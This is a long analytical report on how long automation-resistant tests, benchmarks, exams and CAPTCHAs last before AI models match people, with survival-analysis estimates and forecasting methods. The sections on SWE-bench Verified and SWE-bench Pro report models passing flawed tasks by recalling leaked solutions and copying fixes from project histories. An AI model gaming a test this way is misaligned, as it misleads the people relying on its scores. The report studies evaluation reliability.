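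An exam that prevents AI use may still fail to measure what the course teaches. For example, nobody can design and build a large system in two hours. Oral exams about a finished project avoid this limit, but a student can study AI-written code closely enough to explain it without being able to write it. Workshop participants therefore recommended asking students to change or extend their code on the spot.

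Some teachers now assume AI use and assess what students add. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (Pisan, 2026) describes a course whose 2023 policy did not mention AI tools but which required them by 2026. Students also build a language model from scratch so that they understand the tool they have to use.

*Toward AI-Resilient Assessment in Computer Science Courses in an AI-Native World* (2026) proposes grading only what a student achieves beyond a published AI baseline. Its example is a Rice University assignment on programs that store a large set of items compactly and check, with occasional errors, whether an item is in the set. Before releasing the assignment, the teacher has AI tools attempt it and sets the baseline from strong results. Hume rejected a similar proposal for Anthropic's hiring test, though his applicants had two hours, while students have weeks to improve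 on the model's work. The baseline would still go out of date whenever a better model came out, possibly mid-semester.

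## Which design choices delayed the models

Designers usually combined several defences, so it is rarely clear from a long lag which one worked. For example, the ARC-AGI puzzles were unfamiliar and partly secret, and the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam asked experts for hard questions, then screened out those that models could answer. The table compares seven defences across the six groups of cases. For a test with several human comparisons, it uses whichever gives the longest or shortest lag.

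| Defence | Longest lag | Shortest lag | Tested alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | at most 6 years 8 months (ARC-AGI-1) | about 5 months (ARC-AGI-3) | no; ARC-AGI also kept puzzles private |
| Length of task | more than 16 months (Anthropic's version 1) | at most about 6 months (version 2) | no; version 2 also had a new starting point |
| Expert difficulty | more than 20 months (Humanity's Last Exam) | 10 months (GPQA Diamond) | nearly, in GPQA |
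| Filtering against models | nearly 4 years to a near miss (HellaSwag) | 2 months (SWAG) | nearly, in SWAG |
| Hidden answers | at most 6 years 8 months (ARC-AGI-1) | about 5 months (ARC-AGI-3) | no |
| Continual renewal | 2–9 years (reCAPTCHA's picture grids) | none (Anthropic's data-rearrangement task) | no; each new version also changed the task |
| Supervised conditions | none measured | none measured | no |

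The year a test came out seems to have mattered more than how its designers tried to make it resist automation. Every test known to have lasted more than two years came out before 2020. The Winograd schemas lasted longest, at eight to nine years, although they were everyday questions that anyone could find online. ARC-AGI-3, whose games were unfamiliar and mostly private, lasted about five months.

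Tests of the same kind that came out close together make a fairer comparison, and the best pair is SWAG and HellaSwag. They appeared nine months apart, and both involve predicting what happens next. SWAG used fairly simple models to filter its wrong answers, while HellaSwag used BERT, the strongest model tested. SWAG lasted two months and HellaSwag nearly four years. Filtering doesn't explain the whole difference, because HellaSwag also had longer answers written by a better model, and BERT came out just after SWAG. Even so, this is the clearest case of better design delaying models by years.

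The evidence that longer time limits delay the models is weaker. Hume's second test had half the time limit of his first and lasted less than half as long before models overtook it, but he had also moved the starting point to where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle.

Hiding the answers stops a model from passing by memory but does little to delay one that can do the task. When Epoch AI compared the FrontierMath problems that OpenAI could see with those it could not, GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse on the hidden Tier 4 problems. Snowflake's *Benchmarking Coding Agents at Scale* describes a test that the data company built from 65 changes to its own code, most of them from a codebase of 43 million lines. The agents could not see the checks used to grade them, yet the best agent solved 62 of the 65 tasks at least once in three tries. The figures come from a vendor, and allowing three tries raises the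 score, but the results suggest that secrecy alone does not make ordinary programming work hard for models.

Supervision prevents people from using a model, so it keeps working as models improve. ChatGPT could answer Google's interview questions in early 2023, but an employer who watches candidates answer similar questions still learns something about them.

### Sixty benchmarks and a saturation index

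A few well-known cases may not be typical. Akhtar and colleagues studied a larger sample, but they asked when benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models, not when models catch up with people. They went through 61 reports from model developers and a set of highly cited papers, kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and usable leaderboards, and added others, such as multilingual tests, to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers then recorded the age, size, question format and other properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks.

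They measure saturation, meaning a statistical tie among the leading models near the highest achievable score, with an index based on the scores of the best and fifth-best models, s₁ and s₅, on a test of n questions:

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) ÷ √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) ÷ SE

Index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the difference that chance alone would often produce. If the two models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 "high" and one of at least 0.9 "very high".

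Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best 86%. The index then depends on how many questions the test has.

| | 400 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| √n | 20 | 100 |
| Standard error of the gap | 10.3 points | 4.6 points |
| R | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Index | 0.86 (high) | 0.47 (moderate) |

The models and their scores are the same in both columns, but the shorter test counts as highly saturated and the longer one does not. Larger test sets had lower saturation in the study, and the example shows that the formula itself produces part of that result. Adding questions is still useful because it makes models with similar scores easier to tell apart. It does not make the task harder, so it should not delay the date when a model matches people.

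Akhtar and colleagues divided by √n in their standard error, where the usual formula divides by n, because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise have dominated. This treats a 400-question test as if it had 20 questions. With the usual formula, the standard error in the left-hand column would be 2.3 points and the index would be 0.05, which counts as low. When they recalculated their results with that formula, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the headline count of 29 highly saturated benchmarks out of 60, 14 of them very highly.

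The study did not detect any protection against saturation from keeping test sets private, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, the expected number among those four is two, and a defence that halved the risk would reduce it to one. A sample of four is too small to distinguish that effect from chance.

Of the benchmarks compared by answer format, 28 offer fixed options and 31 require open-ended answers. The two groups were similar in age and showed no meaningful difference in saturation. Multilingual benchmarks looked more durable than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average, which largely explains the gap.

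Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than those written by crowds of paid workers, but the crowd-written ones were also older, so models had had longer to catch up. Akhtar and colleagues say the experts' advantage holds among benchmarks of comparable age, but they still describe age as a confounder, meaning that it could explain the difference. They are less cautious in their abstract, where they present expert writing as a source of resilience. The cases are consistent with a modest benefit at most, since GPQA Diamond's expert-written questions lasted 10 months.

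Even the effect of age is uncertain. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that is not statistically significant. In a regression on several properties together, age and test size had the most consistent effects. The study recorded each benchmark's leaderboard at only one time, so it cannot show what caused the saturation. For example, the 40 benchmarks with documented faults were more saturated than the other 20, but they were also older. Models may have exploited the faults, or researchers may have had more time to find faults in older tests.

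The index can also give a different result from a comparison with people. Akhtar and colleagues list ARC-AGI among the expert-written benchmarks that remain unsaturated, but o3 outscored the average person on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024.

### Renewing the questions

Akhtar and colleagues recommend updating benchmarks regularly and cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation. However, Dynabench was not among the 60 benchmarks they studied. Two that were, LiveBench and LiveCodeBench, add new questions over time but scored 0.99 and 0.77 on their index. The leading models were bunched at about 79% on LiveBench, so the researchers regard it as stalled rather than solved.

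*Dynabench* (2021) introduced a platform on which people write questions to fool the best current model. Once developers have a better model, people write a new round of questions to fool that one. Each round should therefore start out hard, even if models quickly learned the previous round.

People find it harder to fool better models. *Dynabench* describes an earlier project in which the rate at which paid workers found genuine errors fell below one in ten in later rounds. In another, each valid question took longer to write as the model improved, and people became worse at answering the questions. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021) followed the process through 20 rounds of 550 examples each. Workers fooled an unchanging model at a roughly constant rate, but they fooled a model updated between rounds less and less often.

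*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) examines a related use of renewal, training better models on the questions that fooled earlier ones. In the simplest design, it finds no provable benefit beyond three rounds, even assuming that workers can find all of a model's errors. More complicated designs, which run several such processes and combine the results, may do better. The result concerns training, so it does not limit how long a renewed test can stay hard, but it weakens the hope that more rounds will always reveal something new.

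Renewing a test mainly protects against contamination, because a model cannot have memorised a question that did not exist when it was trained. It does not protect against models getting better at the task. ARC Prize has released three versions of its test, and models beat each replacement faster than the version before it. A designer who plans to renew a test should therefore expect to build a series of short-lived ones.

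### Tests that rejected correct answers

The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. In each task, a model receives a bug report from a real software project and must repair the code. Hidden tests then check the repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) found that much of the remaining difficulty lay in the tests.

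OpenAI had released this set in 2024 after three experts checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, so the faults had survived one careful review. For the new audit, it took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers examine each. They found serious flaws in 59.4%, or 82 tasks:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded a particular way of writing the solution. One required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned.
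- In 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not asked for. In one, the description covered a single fault but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

If all 82 tasks were impossible and the other 418 were sound, a model that solved every sound task would score 83.6%. The best score was less than three points below that. To reach 90%, a model would also have to pass 32 of the flawed tasks.

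Models can pass flawed tasks if they have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning referred to release notes for a later version of the software, which named the setting that the tests required. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each recall specific details of some tasks or their solutions. Because flawed tests lowered scores on SWE-bench Verified and contamination raised them, the scores do not reliably show when models caught up.

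OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while teams of five engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, estimates that 15–24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

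A score of 80.3% means that the best model passed 587 tasks, but by OpenAI's lower count of broken tasks, only 531 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some of these had tests so lax that an incomplete repair could pass, which the engineers identified as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. The model may have passed others by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

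Lax tests can make a model appear to catch up too early. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which AI agents tried to repair 112 security bugs. The newest Claude model in the study stopped the program from crashing about 90% of the time, but its repairs passed the tests written by the software's maintainers only about 61% of the time. A benchmark that checked only for crashes would have reported the higher figure. The stricter tests also wrongly failed one correct repair, because the agent's own test clashed with the maintainers' file.

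### Starting from near zero

Ofir Press, a co-creator of SWE-bench, advises designers to make new benchmarks so hard that current models fail almost completely. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) reports his view that a benchmark is already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch, and suggests a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. Press goes further, proposing a target of "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero.

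A low starting score leaves room to measure improvement, but these cases give little reason to expect that it lengthens the lag. GPQA started at 39%, and its Diamond subset lasted 10 months. ARC-AGI-2, on which o3 scored 3% soon after launch, lasted about 11 months, and ARC-AGI-3 started at 0.50% and lasted about five. WinoGrande started at 79.1%, close to the level at which Press considers a benchmark dead, yet models took up to three and a half years to reach a near miss on it.

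A model may score near zero because it lacks one thing that the next release adds, so a low score doesn't show how hard the problem is to fix. On ARC-AGI-3, much of the difference in scores came from whether the harness let the model keep its earlier reasoning.

Near-zero scores are also uninformative. In Esposito and Zhang's formal model, a question separates AI models best when its difficulty is close to their ability, and a question far too hard for all of them separates them no better than one far too easy. A benchmark built on the "-200%" principle would therefore give researchers almost no information until models had improved a great deal.

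In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, shash42 makes a stronger objection, arguing that designers who want low scores are tempted to discard any question a current model can solve. As with Humanity's Last Exam, a later model then scores higher partly because it makes different mistakes from the earlier one, so the benchmark exaggerates progress. Aiming for low scores also favours faulty questions, as Ríos argued about the same exam.

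Shash42 wants designers to look for the lowest score that remains after someone has tried hard to raise it. Before release, they could train a small model on similar questions or ask a coding agent to look for shortcuts. In earlier work, shash42 and colleagues found that a simple classifier could answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a test about images, without seeing the images. This advice fits the cases better than Press's starting range does. Hume did something similar when he gave Claude more test-time compute before adopting his data-rearrangement task, and this kept him from using a test that the model could already pass.

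### What resistance costs

Making a task harder for models often makes it less like real work. Hume's puzzles barely resemble the job he is hiring for, and few people do anything like ARC-AGI's games for a living. El Filali and Bedar report that Press also wants benchmarks to use natural tasks, such as fixing real bugs, because solving them would make people more productive. This is hard to combine with his advice on low scores, since models have had a lot of practice at natural tasks.

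Real work is also hard to mark automatically. According to OpenAI, many of SWE-bench Pro's faults arose because programmers wrote the original descriptions for colleagues who could ask questions, and wrote the tests to check one particular solution. *Senior SWE-Bench* (2026), from the data company Snorkel AI, tries to keep instructions as brief as a message to a colleague. It contrasts them with a SWE-bench Pro task whose instructions run to 6,008 characters and name about 39 pieces of code. Because correct solutions to such brief instructions can look very different, fixed tests don't work, so Snorkel AI uses an AI agent that follows instructions from experts to write new tests for each solution. This approach makes the task more realistic, but a mistake by the agent could affect the score.

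Wei notes in *Successful language model evals* that most popular benchmarks use very simple marking, such as multiple choice, checking a number or running tests on code. Designers who don't use simple marking have to pay people to grade the answers. For GDPval, a benchmark of professional work, experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI describes it as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Hard questions are expensive even when a program can mark them. The prizes for Humanity's Last Exam came to $500,000, not including the cost of reviewers or audits.

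CAPTCHAs and survey checks are limited by how much effort they can demand of the people who have to take them, so they can't use expert-level difficulty or length, the defences that helped expert exams and Hume's first test.

HellaSwag shows that a test can become harder for models without becoming harder for people, since BERT did far worse on it than on SWAG while people did better. To achieve this, the designers had people check the questions repeatedly and discarded many of them.

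Supervised exams and interviews can use ordinary, realistic tasks because candidates have no model to help them. However, they require more staff time with each additional candidate, whereas writing a take-home test takes nearly the same amount of work for ten candidates as for a thousand.

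## Base rates: how long such tasks have lasted

Designers who accept the drawbacks of making a task resistant to automation need some idea of how long the resistance will last. Past cases provide a base rate, meaning the share of earlier tasks that models overtook within a given time. Fourteen of those cases have dates precise enough to use.

A task in this table counts as overtaken once a model has reached or come within one percentage point of the listed human score. HellaSwag therefore counts, because GPT-4 was 0.3 points short, but WinoGrande does not, because the best documented score was 2.8 points short.

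| Task | First used or published | Overtaken, or last checked | Human comparison | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAG | August 2018 | October 2018 | one expert, 85% | 2 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | September 2026 | median successful player, 100% | 5 |
| Anthropic's version 2 | May 2025 or later | by November 2025 | best applicant in two hours | at most 6 |
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | February 2026 | September 2026 | 90% mark | not yet after 7 |
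| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | September 2024 | experts with PhDs, about 70% | 10 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | February 2026 | average person, 60–75% | 11 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | September 2026 | 90% mark | 14 |
| Anthropic's version 1 | early 2024 | May 2025 | almost all applicants | about 16 |
| Open CaptchaWorld | May 2025 | September 2026 | people, 93.3% | not yet after 16 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | September 2026 | 90% mark | not yet after 20 |
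| WinoGrande | July 2019 | end of 2022 | majority of three, 94.0% | not yet after 41 |
| HellaSwag | May 2019 | March 2023 | majority of five, 95.6% | 46 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | November 2019 | December 2024 | average person, 64.2% | 61 |
| Winograd schemas | 2011 | November 2019 | contest's 90% mark | about 100 |

The ARC-AGI-3 lag applies to the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps a model's earlier reasoning. The Winograd lag could be off by about six months, depending on which date in 2011 counts as the start.

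Other cases have dates too vague to include, among them reCAPTCHA's picture grids (two to nine years), photographed Parsons problems (at most 11 months) and attention checks. When Hume described Anthropic's puzzle test, it had been in use too briefly to affect the results.

### Estimating the median when some tasks still stand

Models had not overtaken four of the 14 tasks as of the last reported scores, so those lags are right-censored. Dropping the four tasks gives a median lag of 12.5 months, and treating them as overtaken on the day of the last check gives 15 months. Both methods make tasks look shorter-lived than they were. *SATzilla* (2011), which describes a system for choosing among programs that solve logic puzzles, recommends using each censored time as a lower bound instead.

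The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which *Too much information* (2022) applies to the running times of such programs, does this. It calculates S(t), the share of tasks that last longer than t months:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

Each lag up to t at which models overtook a task contributes one term. In that term, d is the number of tasks overtaken at that lag, and n is the number still at risk just before it. A task is at risk until models overtake it or its record ends.

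| Months | Task overtaken | At risk | Multiply by | Share still standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | SWAG | 14 | 13/14 | 93% |
| 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 13 | 12/13 | 86% |
| 6 | Anthropic's version 2 | 12 | 11/12 | 79% |
| 10 | GPQA Diamond | 10 | 9/10 | 71% |
| 11 | ARC-AGI-2 | 9 | 8/9 | 63% |
| 14 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8 | 7/8 | 55% |
| 16 | Anthropic's version 1 | 7 | 6/7 | 47% |
| 46 | HellaSwag | 3 | 2/3 | 31% |
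| 61 | ARC-AGI-1 | 2 | 1/2 | 16% |
| about 100 | Winograd schemas | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The number at risk drops from 12 to 10 between the third and fourth rows because models overtook Anthropic's version 2 and the record of the Next-Gen CAPTCHAs ends at seven months, with the puzzles still standing. The end of that record lowers the number at risk from then on but does not itself reduce the share still standing. By convention, Open CaptchaWorld still counts as at risk at 16 months, the month of its last check.

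The median is 16 months, when the share first drops below half. This figure is rough because there are so few tasks. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the error of a Kaplan–Meier estimate, gives the 47% a standard error of 14 percentage points and a 95% range of about 20% to 74%.

The median is also sensitive to small changes in the rules, because models overtook none of these tasks between 16 and 46 months. If slightly more than half of the tasks had lasted more than 16 months, the median would have been years longer.

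| Change to the count | Still standing after 16 months | Median in months |
|---|---|---|
| none | 47% | 16 |
| HellaSwag not overtaken | 47% | 16 |
| ARC-AGI-3 scored in the Standard harness | 51% | 46 |
| both of these changes | 51% | 61 |
| reCAPTCHA's picture grids added | 51% | 24–46 |
| picture grids and photographed Parsons problems added | 47% | 16 |
| most demanding human comparison for every task | 64% | 80 |

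Applying a strict rule to HellaSwag raises the share of tasks lasting beyond 46 months from 31% to 47%, but it doesn't change the median, because models had overtaken more than half of the tasks by then. The last row applies strict rules to every task. It requires models to beat the strongest applicants on Anthropic's first test, the two top testers on ARC-AGI-1 and the majority vote on SWAG, and it counts every near miss as a task not yet overtaken. These rules raise the median to 80 months. About half of these tasks lasted more than 16 months under ordinary human comparisons, but that figure is a poor guide to how long the best people stay ahead.

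The Kaplan–Meier estimate also assumes that a task's record ends for reasons unrelated to how close models are to overtaking it. WinoGrande breaks this assumption because researchers tend to stop running old tests once scores are high. The newest models have probably outscored people on it without anyone publishing the result. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked at 39 models on 14 benchmarks and found scores for only 42% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. WinoGrande and HellaSwag were among the benchmarks missing scores for later models.

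Even a recent paper can rely on outdated results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, July 2026) lists ARC-AGI-2 among the tasks on which people keep a clear advantage, citing results up to the end of 2025, but a model had already passed the average person on it in February 2026.

### Whether newer tests fall sooner

Evidence is mixed for the common view that each generation of tests lasts less time than the one before. In its 2023 post *Plotting Progress in AI*, the company Contextual AI wrote that models saturated GLUE, a collection of language tests, within a year, and SuperGLUE, a replacement meant to last longer, even faster. Esposito and Zhang cite a figure of under 18 months for SuperGLUE, so it could have lasted longer than GLUE. Contextual AI also noted that scores rose slightly less steeply on the harder benchmarks that came next.

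*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) describes a similar trend in mathematics. Models took roughly three years to pass 90% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems from 2021, and about as long to master MATH, a harder set from the same year. Grok-3 then scored 93.3% on the 2025 questions of AIME, an American school competition, as soon as they came out. The AIME result is weak evidence that tasks now last less time, because the competition has new questions every year in a format that models had already practised. Counting from the release of the newest questions understates how long the task lasted.

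Comparisons of old and new lags also have a built-in bias. A test published six months ago can have been overtaken only if its lag was six months or less. Suppose designers publish three tests every January, and in every year models take six months to overtake one, 24 months for another and 60 months for the third. Anyone who averages the lags of the tests overtaken by the end of 2026 will see a steep decline:

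| Published | Overtaken by the end of 2026 | Average lag of those |
|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | three of three | 30 months |
| January 2024 | two of three | 15 months |
| January 2026 | one of three | 6 months |

The average lag falls by four-fifths even though tests last as long as they always did, because nobody can observe the long lags yet and the average leaves them out.

Margondai and colleagues' summary of the record has a related limit. They write that "where crossings happen", models have repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. That range excludes tasks on which models remain far behind, however long those tasks end up lasting. One example they list is household chores, which robots complete only 12% of the time.

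A fairer comparison is whether models overtook each task within 18 months of its release. Nine of the 14 tasks are old enough to include, having come out at least 18 months before the latest scores appeared in September 2026. Of the five published before 2020, models overtook only SWAG in that time, and not the Winograd schemas, HellaSwag, WinoGrande or ARC-AGI-1. Of the four published from late 2023 onwards, models overtook GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's version 1 and ARC-AGI-2, but not Humanity's Last Exam.

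AI overtook one of the five older tasks within 18 months, compared with three of the four newer ones. That is a large difference, but it involves only nine tasks. If age made no difference and four of the nine were bound to be overtaken in that time, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the older tasks one time in six.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, applied to each group separately, also uses the five tasks with less than 18 months of follow-up. It suggests that models overtake 74% of the newer tasks within 18 months, compared with 20% of the older ones. The median is 14 months for the newer group and 61 for the older. The newer group's median is the same whichever ARC-AGI-3 harness is used, but the overall median changes. The overall median of 16 months combines two groups that probably differ a great deal, so it describes neither well.

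Models overtook each of the three versions of ARC-AGI sooner after its release than the one before, which also suggests that lags are getting shorter. This sequence does not have the bias in the invented example, because models have overtaken all three versions and no long lag is missing. But it is a single series by one group of designers, and the human comparison changed with the third version.

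Lifespans have probably shortened, though by less than a list of recent defeats would suggest. Models may be improving faster, or designers may be setting new tests closer to what models can already do, and the lags alone cannot show which. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to separate these explanations by placing models and benchmarks on a single numerical scale. Researchers can then compare a test's difficulty with the ability of the models available when it came out, even if those models never took the same tests as later ones.

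### Which designs leave a record

When models beat a task before its release, there is usually no public record of when it happened. Hume's data-rearrangement task is an exception because he wrote about it. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Burnham advises designers to test a few of their harder tasks on models early, and to move on to another project if the models solve them. This saves months of work, but if more designers follow his advice, fewer failed designs will be recorded.

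A few unreported failures would lower the median, because each abandoned design counts as a task with a lag of zero. Adding one to the 14 tasks leaves the median at 16 months, adding two lowers it to 14 months, and adding six lowers it to ten months.

Someone estimating how long a newly published test will last can leave out tasks that AI solved before publication, because the new test has already passed its designers' own checks. But anyone about to spend six months building a test should count them. The early failure rate can be very high for single exam questions, as it was among the attempts to write questions for Humanity's Last Exam.

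Fame also affects the lags, and could shorten or lengthen them. A prize or a place in company announcements gives developers a reason to work on a test, which should shorten its life. ARC-AGI-1 lasted more than four years before its $600,000 competition opened in June 2024, and another six months after that. An obscure test may remain unbeaten because nobody has tried a good model on it. Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's citations and its saturation after allowing for age, so fame may matter less than it seems. However, their sample was mostly widely used benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about neglected ones.

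The 14 tasks belong to only eight families, so they are not independent evidence. Three are versions of ARC-AGI and two are versions of Anthropic's test. HellaSwag was a direct response to the defeat of SWAG, WinoGrande enlarged the Winograd schemas, and several of the same researchers wrote both sets of CAPTCHAs. Keeping only the earliest task in each family gives a median of 16 months, with exactly half of the tasks still unbeaten at that point. Keeping only the latest gives a median of 14 months. Neither choice changes the median much, but the true uncertainty is wider than the 20–74% range, which assumes independent tasks.

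The same advance can also overtake tests from different families. GPT-6 Astra overtook both ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 in September 2026. OpenAI's first two reasoning models, o1 and o3, overtook GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 within three months of each other. Burnham describes three jumps in ability, one around GPT-4, one with reasoning models and one with coding agents. If progress on tests comes in jumps, a test's lag depends heavily on how soon the next jump follows its publication. SWAG's lag, for example, depended heavily on when BERT arrived.

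### What larger samples count

Researchers have studied far more than 14 benchmarks, but mostly to answer other questions. The largest sample, 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision, is in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022). Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues took the scores from Papers With Code, a website that collected published results, and sorted the benchmarks by the shape of the rise in their record scores.

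Ott and colleagues classified 1,079 curves of record scores from 654 benchmarks. The record rose steadily in 460 curves (43%), and in 378 (35%) it rose early and then levelled off. In the other 241 (22%), it stayed almost flat until a late burst, much as scores on the Winograd schemas did. They conclude that progress on any given task is hard to predict and prone to sudden jumps.

These shapes do not show when models caught up with people. Most of the benchmarks lacked reliable human scores, so Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of the total improvement seen so far. If the record on a test goes from 40% to 60% and then to 70%, the first step counts as two-thirds of the improvement and the second as one-third. The test looks finished at 70% even if people score 95%. A curve may level off because models reached the test's ceiling, because they stalled below it, or because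 researchers lost interest.

Gaps in the sample would also make lags hard to calculate. Only 51% of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. The classification included only curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year, which may exclude tests that models solved almost at once. Ott and colleagues estimate that the website had captured about a third of all record results, but that estimate is based on only 14 papers with record scores in a random sample of 365. A missing record could make a test appear to have lasted longer than it did.

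Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google had used to present their models. They counted a benchmark as surpassed once a model from any of these companies scored at least 80%, regardless of how well people scored. By that standard, models had surpassed 27 of the 52.

Of the 25 benchmarks that models had not surpassed, 15 came out in 2025, eight in 2024 and two earlier. Ten therefore date from before 2025. If all 27 surpassed benchmarks do too, models had surpassed 27 of 37 from that period, or 73%, and otherwise the share is lower. Deveci and Ataman see rapid saturation in this pattern, but their figures do not support their claim that models had surpassed "nearly all" benchmarks released before 2025.

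The number of unsolved tests from 2025 is not evidence of rapid saturation either. Deveci and Ataman collected scores in August of that year, when those tests were at most eight months old. In the estimate from the 14 tasks, 79% are still unsolved at eight months. Most tests from 2025 would therefore have been unsolved whether or not lifespans were shrinking. The study records only whether a benchmark had been solved by one date, not how long that took, so it cannot show whether lifespans were shrinking.

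The 80% threshold would also change many of the lags. RoBERTa scored 79.1% when WinoGrande launched, so a model would have needed less than one more point to count as surpassing the benchmark, even though people scored 94%. On GPQA Diamond, the threshold is about ten points above the PhD experts' score.

Contextual AI's chart is the closest thing to a list of how long AI took to match people on each benchmark. It places the human score on each benchmark at 0 and the best score in the benchmark's original paper at −1. HellaSwag starts at 47.3% and people score 95.6%, so a model with 71.5% would appear at about −0.5. The point where a line crosses zero shows the lag. The slopes are harder to compare because they depend on the starting score. A gain of ten percentage points covers a fifth of the distance to the human score on HellaSwag but two-thirds of it on WinoGrande. Contextual AI also chose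 the benchmarks itself and included only well-known ones.

Published durations may start from different dates even for a single test. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) repeats a finding from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report* that models went from near-random answers (33%) to expert level (70%) on PhD-level science questions in 15 months. The lag for GPQA Diamond, a test of that kind, is ten months. The 15 months are probably counted from the release of an early model, whereas the lag is counted from the test's publication.

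How long a task lasted also depends on which event counts as its end. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, selected questions that models available on 24 August 2026 could only just pass. The test kept its intended difficulty for six weeks. In mid-October, the scores of the 108 models on its public leaderboard still spanned 91 percentage points, so the test could still separate models after it had become easier than intended.

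## Forecasting the next lag: methods, record and limits

Someone who has just built a new test can forecast its lag from how long earlier tests lasted, from the scores models get on it, or from how long people take to do it. The first method, the base rate, is the easiest to use because it requires no information about the new test.

### Extending the base rate

AI had overtaken about half of the past tasks within 16 months. Suppose a new task is equally likely to fall in every month that it still stands. The chance that it lasts longer than t months is then

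S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ 16)

This gives a task about a 59% chance of lasting 12 months and about a 35% chance of lasting 24. The hazard, or the chance that AI overtakes a task in the next month if it hasn't already, stays constant here at about 4.2%.

These figures are rough because the sample is small. The share of past tasks that lasted more than 16 months had a 95% range of about 20% to 74%, and applying the same method to that range gives a 12-month chance of 30% to 80%. Using only tests published since late 2023, which had a median of 14 months, gives 55%.

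The hazard is also unlikely to be constant. If it were, a test on which models score 5% would be as likely to survive the next month as one on which they are two points behind people. Only 14% of tasks would remain unbeaten after 46 months, but the estimate from past cases is 31%. Those cases include both fragile and durable tests, so most of the tasks left after the first year or two are durable. Several tests can also be beaten around the same time when a new kind of model appears, as happened with OpenAI's first reasoning models.

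The pace of AI progress changes too. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). If the hazard for every test rose by the same factor, the chance of a test lasting 12 months would fall from 59% to 37%. That probably overstates the effect, because the finding covers only one company, which according to the essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* was partly catching up with its rivals, and because the base rate already includes some tests from the faster period.

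### Fitting a curve to a test's scores

Scores on a test often rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the top. A logistic curve describes this S shape:

score(t) = L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the score at which the curve levels off, k sets how steeply it rises, and m is the month in which it reaches half of L. A forecaster fits the curve to the best scores so far and finds when the curve crosses the human score.

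Early scores are little help in predicting that date, because the bottom of an S-curve looks almost the same whatever its ceiling. In the invented example below, two curves agree to one decimal place for the whole first year.

| Month | Curve with a 100% ceiling | Curve with a 50% ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 6 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 12 | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| 36 | 43% | 31% |
| 61 | 90% | 48% |

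The first curve reaches 90% after about five years and the second never does. Even if we knew the ceiling was 100%, the date would still be uncertain. A curve through the first and last scores would reach 90% in month 54 if the month-12 score had been one percentage point higher (one question on a 100-question test), and in month 72 if it had been one point lower.

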